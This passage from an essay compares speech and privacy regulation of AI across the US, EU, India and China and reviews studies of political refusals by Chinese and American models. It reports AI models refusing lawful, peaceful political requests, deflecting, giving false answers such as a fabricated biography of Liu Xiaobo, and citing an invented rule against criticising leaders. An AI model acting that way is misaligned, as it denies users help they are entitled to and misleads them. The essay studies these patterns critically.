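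Florida and Texas tried to limit that freedom in 2021 with laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Supporters believed the companies were silencing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. The majority also explained that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere merely to produce what it considers a better balance of opinions. The First Amendment therefore does not oblige a platform to carry anyone's speech. Theocharis and colleagues explain that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also gives platforms wide discretion over harmful content but no general duty to remove it.

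American law is individualist in that it restrains the state, but the right at stake in *Moody* belonged to companies. A user has no First Amendment claim against a platform that removes their post. The judgment also left open how far the protection extends when software makes the choices. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked what would happen if a company told an AI tool simply to remove "hateful" content and a language model decided what was hateful. It is unclear whether any human would then have made the expressive choice that the Constitution protects.

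#### The federal order on "woke AI"

The US government has more freedom as a buyer of AI than as a regulator. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when users seek facts and must acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and developers may not intentionally build in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order applies only to federal purchasing and says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" what AI models do in the private market.

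The order's idea of neutrality is directed particularly against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it describes as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. It counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. It cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images. Those images were plainly inaccurate, but Americans disagree about whether systemic racism exists, so a model that avoided the concept would not be neutral either.

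The ban on building in judgements covers only what developers do intentionally. Under Van de Poel's distinction, a model that favours personal independence only because of its training text has an unplanned lean rather than a designed value, so it would not clearly break this rule. The order also lets companies meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or test results.

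*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December 2025 memo from the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The memo exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Its version of the second principle keeps the words "ideological dogmas" but omits the order's example of DEI. Agencies that want more information may ask a company which changes it made to a model to satisfy another government's regulations. A developer that had adapted its model to European or Chinese rules might therefore have to tell US agencies.

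Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting companies evaluate their own models and for not examining existing contracts closely enough. The order was still in force in October 2026, but officials differed in how closely they followed its wording. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, made a new AI contract clause mandatory from 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the agency had cut most references to "unbiased AI principles" after two rounds of public comments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant.

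The Pentagon stayed closer to the original. In a memo of 20 October, it told its purchasing staff that compliance was mandatory and gave them sample wording for contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). None of this prevents a company from selling the public a model that expresses strong political views, but a company that offers one model to everybody may change it for all its customers to keep its federal contracts.

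### Europe restricts more speech and regulates the process

Many European legal systems give more weight than American law to dignity and civility. Theocharis and colleagues point out that Germany's postwar constitution puts human dignity at its core, which helps justify bans on hate speech, Holocaust denial and personal insult even where no harm is imminent. France restricts speech that undermines republican values, and Britain criminalises threatening or abusive speech. European laws vary, however, and Sweden protects speech broadly. A stricter law is also not necessarily more collectivist. A German who sues over an insult defends personal honour, while a ban on Holocaust denial protects both the dignity of survivors and public peace.

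The European Union's Digital Services Act mainly regulates what online services do with illegal content. Content is illegal under the Act if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so an insult can be illegal in Germany and lawful in a neighbouring country. A hosting service must give people a way to report illegal material. If it removes a post, it must tell the user why, and online platforms must also let the user contest the decision. No authority may require a service to monitor everything its users post.

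Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess whether their services create "systemic risks" and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and children. A platform may therefore have to change a recommendation system that spreads lawful but harmful falsehoods, though it need not delete each one. Removing too much content can also be a risk, because free expression is one of the rights the platform has to consider. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

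The law makes large platforms weigh individual rights against public goods and show regulators how they did it. In the United States, a company may settle the same conflict however it likes without explaining why. A platform that applied American standards everywhere would break the law in parts of Europe, while applying German standards everywhere would mean removing much speech that is legal in the United States.

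Democratic governments have begun to quarrel over their different limits on speech. Theocharis and colleagues note that the Trump administration warned Britain during trade talks that British hate speech laws could reduce American platforms' profits. It also threatened Brazil with a 50% tariff over court orders that required American social media companies to remove content.

### India lists the grounds for restriction

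India's constitution guarantees free speech and, in the same article, lists the grounds on which the state may reasonably restrict it. Some concern the nation or the community: the country's sovereignty and integrity, state security, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, and decency or morality. Others, such as contempt of court and defamation, concern courts and individuals. India has a history of communal riots, and its criminal law also punishes people who promote enmity between religious groups.

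Indian courts have limited these powers without rejecting them. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages online. The judges held that the constitution protects discussion and advocacy, even of unpopular views, but that the state may punish incitement. They also upheld the government's power to order the blocking of online material on grounds such as public order and national security. Officials can keep those orders confidential, which makes them hard for users to challenge.

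Unlike the United States, India lets the state order platforms to remove content. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, it relies more on direct orders than on platforms' assessments of their own risks. India, the United States and the EU all have elections and courts that can overrule officials. A developer who sorted countries into "free speech" and "social stability" groups would misrepresent France, India and Brazil by placing them in either group.

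### China sets numerical targets

China regulates AI output far more directly. In July 2023, the government issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which require companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values" and improve the accuracy of their systems' output. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, calls the rules relatively abstract and describes a registration system as their most important means of enforcement. Before a release, companies must submit documents that show how they comply.

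The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). An appendix lists 31 risks in five categories. For each risk, the developer must prepare a minimum number of questions to test the model's answers.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk | Included in refusal tests? |
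|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, damage to the national image, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 | Yes |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or region | 50 | Yes |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | 20 | No |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, unauthorised use of a likeness | 20 | No |
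| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers, for example in medicine | 20 | No |

The list is only partly collectivist. Most of its discrimination rules would be familiar in Europe, and all seven risks in the fourth category concern other people's rights. But the state's political concerns come first and are tested more. The first category also groups incitement to overthrow the socialist system with pornography and terrorism, so a company's good results for that category don't show how its model treats criticism of the government.

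#### From training data to refusals

Before collecting training data, a developer must check a random sample from each proposed source, such as a website. If more than 5% of the material contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, meaning mainly the risks in the first four categories, the developer may not collect data from that source. The developer checks again after collection and then filters the remaining data. In the final assessment, human reviewers examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass.

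The 5% limit applies to whole sources. If 6% of a news site's articles fell under the listed risks, the developer would have to exclude the whole site, including harmless articles such as weather reports and recipes. A model trained under this rule may therefore have less information about a subject than one would expect from its filters.

To check the model's output, the developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks. The standard also requires developers to bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", so an answer's accuracy depends partly on whether most people agree with it.

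The refusal tests use two further sets of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each risk in the first two categories. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. The assessors draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

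A general chatbot therefore has to answer ordinary questions about the political system and refuse those that "obviously" invite illegal content, so it cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether. The developer of a specialised model may leave irrelevant subjects out of the set of questions the model must answer, but then has to include them in the set it must refuse. A cooking assistant, for example, might have to refuse a question about the constitution.

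The standard sets the same 5% limit for both mistakes, but developers write the test questions themselves, and much depends on which ones they choose. A company could pass using one set of plainly forbidden requests and another of harmless ones. The result would show little about how its model handles borderline cases, such as a student asking for the arguments for and against a banned protest. The standard's testing rules don't show how models actually respond to such questions.

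#### How strictly officials enforce it

The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended national standard, not a legally binding one. Bit Wise expected a draft from May 2024 to become binding in practice because companies needed to submit their test questions, keyword lists and rating rules to register. Developers could test their own models or hire an outside agency, but industry insiders said almost none had hired one. The draft did not require testers to try to trick a model into breaking the rules, though other standards covered some attacks of that kind.

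Regulators also ran their own tests before a release, so self-testing did not make the system lenient. Provincial offices often demanded more than the draft did. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. The rules on training data were harder to police. Chinese lawyers doubted that officials could enforce the requirements on where data came from, and one anonymous technology worker in Beijing thought that companies could use forbidden data and conceal it. Alibaba openly asked for looser control over training data and for more of the restrictions to apply to a model's output. The final version nevertheless kept the 5% limit and added detail on personal information and copyright. CSET questions whether officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese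 companies compete to release new models quickly.

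## Do models that restrict political speech follow a culture or a government?

A Chinese chatbot might decline a political question because its training text and raters come from a public that values social harmony, and its answers reflect that public's distaste for open political conflict. Or it might decline because its developer is following government instructions, such as the refusal tests in China's national standard. Users see the same refusal in both cases, but a developer who wants to respect Chinese culture has reason to copy it only if it comes from the culture.

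The two explanations predict different behaviour:

| Comparison | If the model reflects a public that values harmony | If the model carries out state instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Reserve about most heated subjects | Refusals concentrated on what the state restricts |
| Requests about China and about other countries | Similar caution, since unrest does harm anywhere | Far more refusals about China |
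| Support for the government and opposition to it | Few objections to peaceful support | Refusals wherever the state sees a threat, even in support |
| Values outside politics | Answers close to those of the Chinese public | No particular pattern |

None of these comparisons is decisive alone, because people may care more about peace at home than abroad, and a government may share its citizens' values.

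### What an authoritarian government has reason to fear

The state explanation is easier to test with a theory of what such a government wants to suppress. In studies of censorship in China published in 2013 and 2014, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that even very harsh criticism of the government could stay online, while censors concentrated on material with collective-action potential, meaning it could help people organise and act together.

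Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, summarise the reasoning for this theory. Criticism is useful to rulers who cannot learn about failures from competitive elections. The central government can use a complaint about a corrupt mayor to decide where to step in. Organising is more dangerous, because people's willingness to protest depends on how many others they expect to join. Suppose 1,000 people in a town oppose a new tax, and each would join a protest of at least 300. If they all expect a crowd of 50, nobody goes. A post that calls the tax unjust barely changes the turnout they expect, but a post that names a time and place and attracts 400 promises to attend could raise it above 300, even if the post is polite.

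Expectations are especially unreliable under repression because people publicly express views they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. If everyone pretends to be content, opponents of the government can't tell how many people agree with them, and anything that reveals the number can set off a sudden change.

The theory implies that a nervous government may also restrict people who want to organise in its favour, because people who learn to organise for it could later organise against it. A public that simply disliked discord would have less reason to object to a pro-government rally.

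### Which questions Chinese models refused

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and early 2025. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

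When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Such errors could come from filters or from censored training text, which leaves a model with little information about the people censors have removed.

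Pan and Xu considered explanations other than government rules. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language mattered much less than whether the developer was Chinese. This is evidence against Chinese training text as the main cause, since that would probably have produced a much larger difference between the languages. The gap between Chinese and other models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, including regulations and historical events. If the cause were Chinese companies having fewer resources or customers with different tastes, their models would probably have stood out on these topics too.

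Neither comparison excludes a cultural cause. Chinese companies may rely on Chinese raters, who could teach a model to be reticent in every language. The 30 milder topics left out dissidents and repression, and a public that disliked political conflict might be comfortable with the topics that remained. Pan and Xu warn that their observational study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals, and conclude only that regulation may be an important factor.

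The timing of refusals is further evidence, because a culture rarely changes within a few months. The version of ChatGLM in the study predates China's Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, and refused least often of the four Chinese models, though its academic origins might also explain that. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia passages on 421 topics. DeepSeek refused topics that are sensitive in China at high rates, while OpenAI's systems did not. But OpenAI's refusals also shifted without announcement. GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion in early September 2025, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send the drugs by post. The timing doesn't prove that the bill was the cause, but a sudden change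 in American attitudes to abortion is an unlikely explanation.

### The same request in Wuhan and in Lyon

Liu and colleagues came closer to separating the two explanations by changing one feature of a request at a time. They wrote 216 political requests from an ordinary citizen, all lawful and non-violent, on 18 topics such as pension reform and rules for online speech. Half asked for help organising other people, for example for a petition or a strike, and half asked for help with research and writing that the citizen would do alone. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

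The table shows how often four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones explicitly refused these requests in English.

| Type of request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Writing alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

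Setting a request in China instead of a foreign democracy raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical framework for a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but refused for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels. A general dislike of disorder would not produce such a large difference, because a strike is as disruptive in France as in China.

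Someone who favours the cultural explanation could reply that people care most about harmony in their own country. That does not explain as easily why supporting the government did so little to prevent refusals. Among pro-government requests, the Chinese models refused 23.6% of those for solitary writing and 53.7% of those for organising. Among anti-government requests, the figures were 41.7% and 65.7%. Organising therefore added 27 percentage points on average, while opposing the government added 15. The models were more likely to refuse a citizen who wanted to rally peaceful support for the government than one acting alone who wanted to criticise it. The collective-action theory predicts this, whereas a preference for harmony would more naturally produce the opposite. Organising in itself accounts for only a small part of the increase, since it added just 8 points for non-political activities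 such as a charity book drive.

The Chinese models refused 42% of the requests for solitary criticism, which fits the theory less well, because King, Pan and Roberts had found that censors often tolerate criticism. The models could usually tell criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, the three models that never declined this task correctly labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. The extra refusals may occur because a developer risks more by giving an answer that officials dislike than by refusing needlessly. Under the threshold rule for content moderation, this would mean that the company gives missed harm a very high weight. Liu and colleagues also could not rule out that training against other kinds of harm had made the models refuse political requests.

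The Chinese models also refused about a quarter of the requests set in foreign democracies, while the American models refused none. A petition in Lyon poses little threat to the Chinese government, so these refusals might reflect a wider cultural reserve about politics, or just crude filtering.

#### A weak result between countries

A broader comparison between Chinese and American models was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between the two countries' models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But about 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would produce a difference at least this large, so the result could be due to chance (p = 0.243). When the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared.

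This test is also weak evidence of how models treat citizens' speech. Its political requests came from a set about abuses such as rigging elections, censoring the press and suppressing opposition, so refusing them might protect the public from its rulers.

#### From refusing to deflecting

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese. Organising had an effect of 29 points, almost the same as in English. The gap between requests set in China and in foreign democracies remained but was 42 points smaller. The models also deflected in 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. For example, they recommended official channels or gave heavily qualified advice without openly refusing. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap between China and foreign democracies, but it was still smaller than in English. A test that counts only explicit refusals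 would therefore make these models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

Many of the newest models seldom refuse political questions. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's often endorsed official positions instead, though not always. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and described extensive documentation. Ozerov mostly asked for information and opinions rather than help with organising, which may partly explain why refusals were rarer than in Liu's experiment.

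Chinese models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and generally less favourable when told they were deployed in the United States. This looks more like adjustment to an audience or jurisdiction than a fixed cultural outlook. However, Ozerov's measure counts both agreement with official positions and general support for government authority, so it cannot distinguish a model that follows instructions from one that reflects a view many citizens sincerely hold.

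#### Values outside politics

If cultural values caused the refusals, Chinese models should resemble the Chinese public on other subjects too. The evidence for this is mixed. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models with human answers to the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on moral concerns, and found that all the models answered more like Americans. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that two DeepSeek models stayed close to American survey answers even when researchers wrote in Chinese or told them to answer from a Chinese perspective. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen closely matched China's scores on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, but DeepSeek did not, and it scored as low as American models on acceptance of hierarchy.

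The cultural explanation is therefore harder to apply to DeepSeek. Its models refuse many questions about Chinese politics, but their answers about values in general look largely American. Language models' survey answers are unstable, so the exact distance between their answers and those of people in a given country means little. Still, if DeepSeek's models had absorbed Chinese culture deeply enough to avoid politics, their other answers should show more of that culture.

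### State media in the training text

A government can also influence models whose developers it doesn't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this influence through training data. They compared about 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department and articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this material in the dataset.

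The researchers then tested how such text affects a model. They further trained copies of Llama 2, an open American model with little Chinese in its training data, on scripted news, other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web text. Almost 80% of the time, the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model did. The other texts also made the model's answers more favourable, but by less. Since all three kinds of text were in Chinese, the language alone can't explain the extra effect of the scripted articles. People wrote much of the ordinary web text under censorship too, so its smaller effect can't be put down to culture alone.

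Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers asked those models the same political questions in English and Chinese. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language. When the questions were about China, they judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for other questions, as chance would predict. With a language model as judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus.

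The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English if the country had little press freedom. Culture might explain some of this correlation, because countries with little press freedom often score as collectivist on indices that count freedom as part of individualism. The retraining experiment is better evidence that state media can make models describe a government more favourably.

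Waight and colleagues give developers a reason not to treat text in a language as a sample of what its speakers think. The Chinese web contains many copies of what officials wrote and lacks much of what censors deleted. A model can learn a government's views from this text without any official giving its developer an order. But this influence is mainly political. Documents about football and the weather matched state media no more often than average, so the study is little evidence that propaganda taught GPT to prefer a family-centred insurance slogan in Chinese.

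### Why American models hesitate to criticise some leaders

Refusals that resemble state censorship don't always come from state instructions. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models, eight of them American, in March that year, using English requests for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively punish criticism of the authorities, and 14% of those about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

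Individual models varied widely around these averages. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about the same share for both groups. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% for the restrictive group and 16% for the other. It produced all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. It sometimes justified such refusals by citing a supposed rule against criticising any political leader.

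The models' refusals did not consistently match the law of the country in question. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four free countries. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every requested flyer against Turkey's president, although Turkey punishes such criticism.

More plausibly, developers trained the models to keep users out of danger. When the researchers asked for yes-or-no opinions, the models that gave one were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments, but also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against them. Their answers often mentioned legal risks and safety. Adopting those governments' views would not explain why the models were less likely to recommend supporting them.

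Liu's experiment suggests the same. When requests involved organising, the American models refused pro-government ones 7 points more often and anti-government ones 22 points more often, as one would expect if the concern were the user's safety. In the Chinese models, the increases were 30 and 24 points, so organising raised refusals at least as much when it supported the government. But safety is a weak reason for refusing to write a limerick, and the Oversight Board, whose study could not establish the cause of the refusals, warns that the reasons models give for their behaviour are unreliable.

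Whatever the cause, such refusals can extend one country's restrictions to another. A Saudi exile in Sydney who asks for a flyer against the crown prince may get no help, although Australian law allows the flyer. The Board calls this censorship by proxy. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, points out that neither the Board's study nor Waight's shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies. Open models can also spread restrictions across borders. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites research that traced censorship in DeepSeek-R1 to the model's weights, the internal numbers it learned in training. A copy running on a foreign company's computers would therefore still contain the censorship.

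### Would the public choose these limits?

Someone who accepts that Chinese models follow state instructions can still defend the refusals, because a government may want what most of its people want. Stability is a public good because riots and civil wars kill people and destroy livelihoods, even among those who take no interest in politics. India, a democracy, also lets the state restrict speech to preserve public order. Many Chinese citizens may sincerely accept limits on speech in exchange for safety, even though officials wrote those limits.

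This defence works better for some restrictions than for others. A model that refuses to help plan a riot protects public peace. But all the requests in Liu's experiment were lawful and peaceful, and a petition can settle a grievance before it leads to a riot. A false biography of Liu Xiaobo doesn't protect anyone. DeepSeek also refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. Few tourists would want the model to refuse, even if they value harmony.

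The defence also needs evidence that people want these particular limits. Evidence of collectivism in general isn't enough, because a woman can put her duty to her parents before her career and still want to organise a petition against the mayor. Surveys could in principle supply the evidence, but preference falsification makes them hard to interpret. Let t be the share of people who truly support a restriction, and f the share of its opponents who tell the interviewer that they support it. Then:

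reported support = t + f(1 − t)

Suppose 90% of respondents say they support the restriction. If half of its opponents hide their opinion, true support is 80%. If four in five do, it is 50%. The survey result is the same in both cases, so nobody can calculate true support from it without knowing what share of opponents hide their opinion.

Researchers can reduce the problem with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has revealed an opinion on it. The method works only if respondents trust it, and its estimates are less precise than those from a direct question.

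Even sincere answers depend on what people have been able to read. Someone who has never heard of a banned protest can't judge whether the government was right to ban it. Their support for banning such protests is real, but it is weak evidence of what they would choose with fuller information. Repression doesn't prove that a hidden majority disagrees with the government either, so it doesn't entitle a foreign developer to substitute its own country's views. The Oversight Board recommends that companies tell users when a legal restriction or government request has shaped an answer, and name the country and the restriction. A user in Wuhan would then know that a refusal came from an official rule rather than the model's estimate of local opinion.

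## Whose privacy should a system protect, the person's or the group's?

Privacy rules limit what data developers can train an AI system on and what the system can reveal about people. As with rules about speech, a person, a community and a government may want different things from them. Suppose a health ministry collects clinic records from a village of 200 people, 60 of whom have hepatitis B, and publishes only the total. Nobody can tell from the total which villagers are ill, but an employer in the nearest town may turn away anyone with an address in the village, including the 140 who are well. Whether the ministry has violated anyone's privacy depends on what privacy is and whether a village, as well as a person, can have it.

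### Control, dignity and fitting flows

The American legal scholar Alan Westin gave the best-known account of privacy as control in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). He defined privacy as the claim of individuals, groups or institutions to decide for themselves when, how and how much others learn about them. One of his four states of privacy was intimacy, in which a small unit such as a couple shuts other people out. Many later definitions kept the idea of control but left out groups. The lawyer Charles Fried, quoted in Shmatikov's lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves".

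In practice, control usually means consent. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, finds this model fundamentally flawed because it assumes people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. A patient at the village clinic cannot foresee that her record, added to 59 others, will lead to her neighbour losing a job. Even if she did foresee it, she could not consent on her neighbour's behalf.

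Privacy law has also served purposes other than control. In *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy*, Whitman (2004) contrasted American privacy, which mainly protects liberty against the state, with continental European privacy, which mainly protects dignity, including a person's public image. CDT, a digital rights organisation in Washington, summarises the American demand as "leave me alone" and the European one as "respect me", and traces the second to old laws of honour and insult. Whitman describes a levelling up in Europe, where ordinary people gained the respect that once belonged to aristocrats. In the village example, the American tradition would focus on what officials may do with the records, and the European one on how the villagers now appear to others. Phenomenal World's *Discretion Differential* cautions that the division is far from neat. Still, if two individualist regions can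 differ on what privacy is for, developers can't infer from a country's individualism score which protections its people expect.

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, instead judges a flow of information by whether it follows the norms of its setting, such as medicine, school or friendship. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* gives the example of patients who don't mind when their doctor shares their records with another doctor but object when the doctor sells them to a marketing company. To judge a flow, one has to specify whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type it is and on what conditions it is shared. A clinic may send diagnoses to the health ministry in confidence so that the ministry can order vaccines. If a total for 200 people then reaches an employer, the recipient and the purpose have changed. One could object that the theory covers only personal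 information and that such a total isn't personal, even though it has personal consequences.

Because the norms come from social settings, the theory can fit societies with very different customs. This is also a weakness, since a local custom may be unjust. If fathers in the village routinely read their adult daughters' medical records, that flow of information follows an established norm. Nissenbaum answers, in a passage from her later book that Internet2 reproduces, that norms must also be in harmony with local and general values, ends and purposes. The fathers' custom would fail this test if it led daughters to avoid the clinic, because the clinic is there to treat them.

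Researchers who build on this theory to make language models more discreet often skip that second step. *Position* (2025) criticises them for using "context" to mean the task at hand rather than a sphere of social life, and for using statutes or crowdsourced preferences in place of privacy norms. If the crowd comes from one country, a model trained on its preferences learns that country's opinions about who should know what, but not the purposes people would need to question those opinions.

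### Views that start from the group

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information, thinks the usual privacy debate overlooks groups. In *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy* (2014), he compares most people to sardines. Each fish may think the net is meant for it, but the fishermen want the shoal, so saving the fish means protecting the shoal. *Big Data and Large Numbers of People* defines group privacy as a right that a group holds as a group, just as a nation holds the right of self-determination. It adds that digital technologies mostly target people as members of groups rather than as individuals. The 2017 book *Group Privacy*, edited by Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, established the term.

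In 1942 the Census Bureau of the United States, an individualist country, gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for areas as small as a city block. The counts contained no names, but the army still used them to plan the removal of these people from the West Coast.

Someone who agrees with Kukathas that a group has no interests apart from its members' can reply that each detained person was wronged, so individual rights are enough. This reply works well in the case of the employer in the town, because a law against rejecting applicants for their address would protect every villager without anyone having to decide whether villages have rights.

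Individual consent works less well when the harm is to something the members of a group share. Starting in 1990, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, to study diabetes. Scientists later used the samples for research on schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. The research on origins contradicted the tribe's account of where it began, which affected even members who had never given blood. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples. Asking each donor for better consent would have met part of the complaint, but it would not have given the tribe as a whole a say about its history.

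Cases like this motivated the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Communities should benefit from data about them and have authority over how others collect and use it. Those who use the data must be able to show how their work supports the community, and its members' rights and wellbeing should guide the work throughout. The principles are a response to an earlier set called FAIR, under which researchers should make data easy to find, access, combine and reuse. Open data is useful to AI companies looking for training text, but it gives a community no way to refuse. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has declined to give its recordings of Māori speech to outside technology companies and has built its own speech recognition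 instead.

People outside Indigenous communities may also want to keep parts of their culture out of AI systems. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) asked people in countries including Brazil, Japan, Nigeria and the United States whether there are aspects of their culture that generative AI should never represent. Someone who answers yes may not be thinking of personal data, so a company could comply with every data protection law and still do what that person objects to.

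Group privacy is difficult to protect in practice because somebody has to speak for the group. This difficulty is easy to miss in the tribe's case because the Havasupai have a council. Helm, in *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data*, points to groups that algorithms create without the members' knowledge, such as everyone whose typing has slowed in a way that suggests early Parkinson's disease. According to Kammourieh, Baar and colleagues, even the analysts may not know that they have singled out a group. Members of such groups can't meet, elect anyone or withhold consent, so only general limits on what companies may infer would protect them.

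#### Ubuntu and Confucian accounts

Ubuntu, an ethical tradition of southern Africa, holds that a person becomes a person through other people. In 2007 three South African scholars, Hanno Olinger, Johannes Britz and Martin Olivier, argued that Ubuntu leaves little room for privacy as a personal entitlement because it prizes openness within the community. But the same premise can support confidentiality. If people are who they are through their relationships, leaking a neighbour's diagnosis harms more than one person. South Africa's data protection act covers living people and, where applicable, legal entities such as companies, so it gives some protection to an incorporated cooperative but none to an unincorporated village.

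In a famous passage of the *Analects*, a governor boasts that when a man in his district stole a sheep, the man's son testified against him. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers and sons conceal such things for each other, and that this is what uprightness means. The story supports a family's privacy from the state, but not a son's privacy from his father, which is the kind a teenager with a phone is most likely to want.

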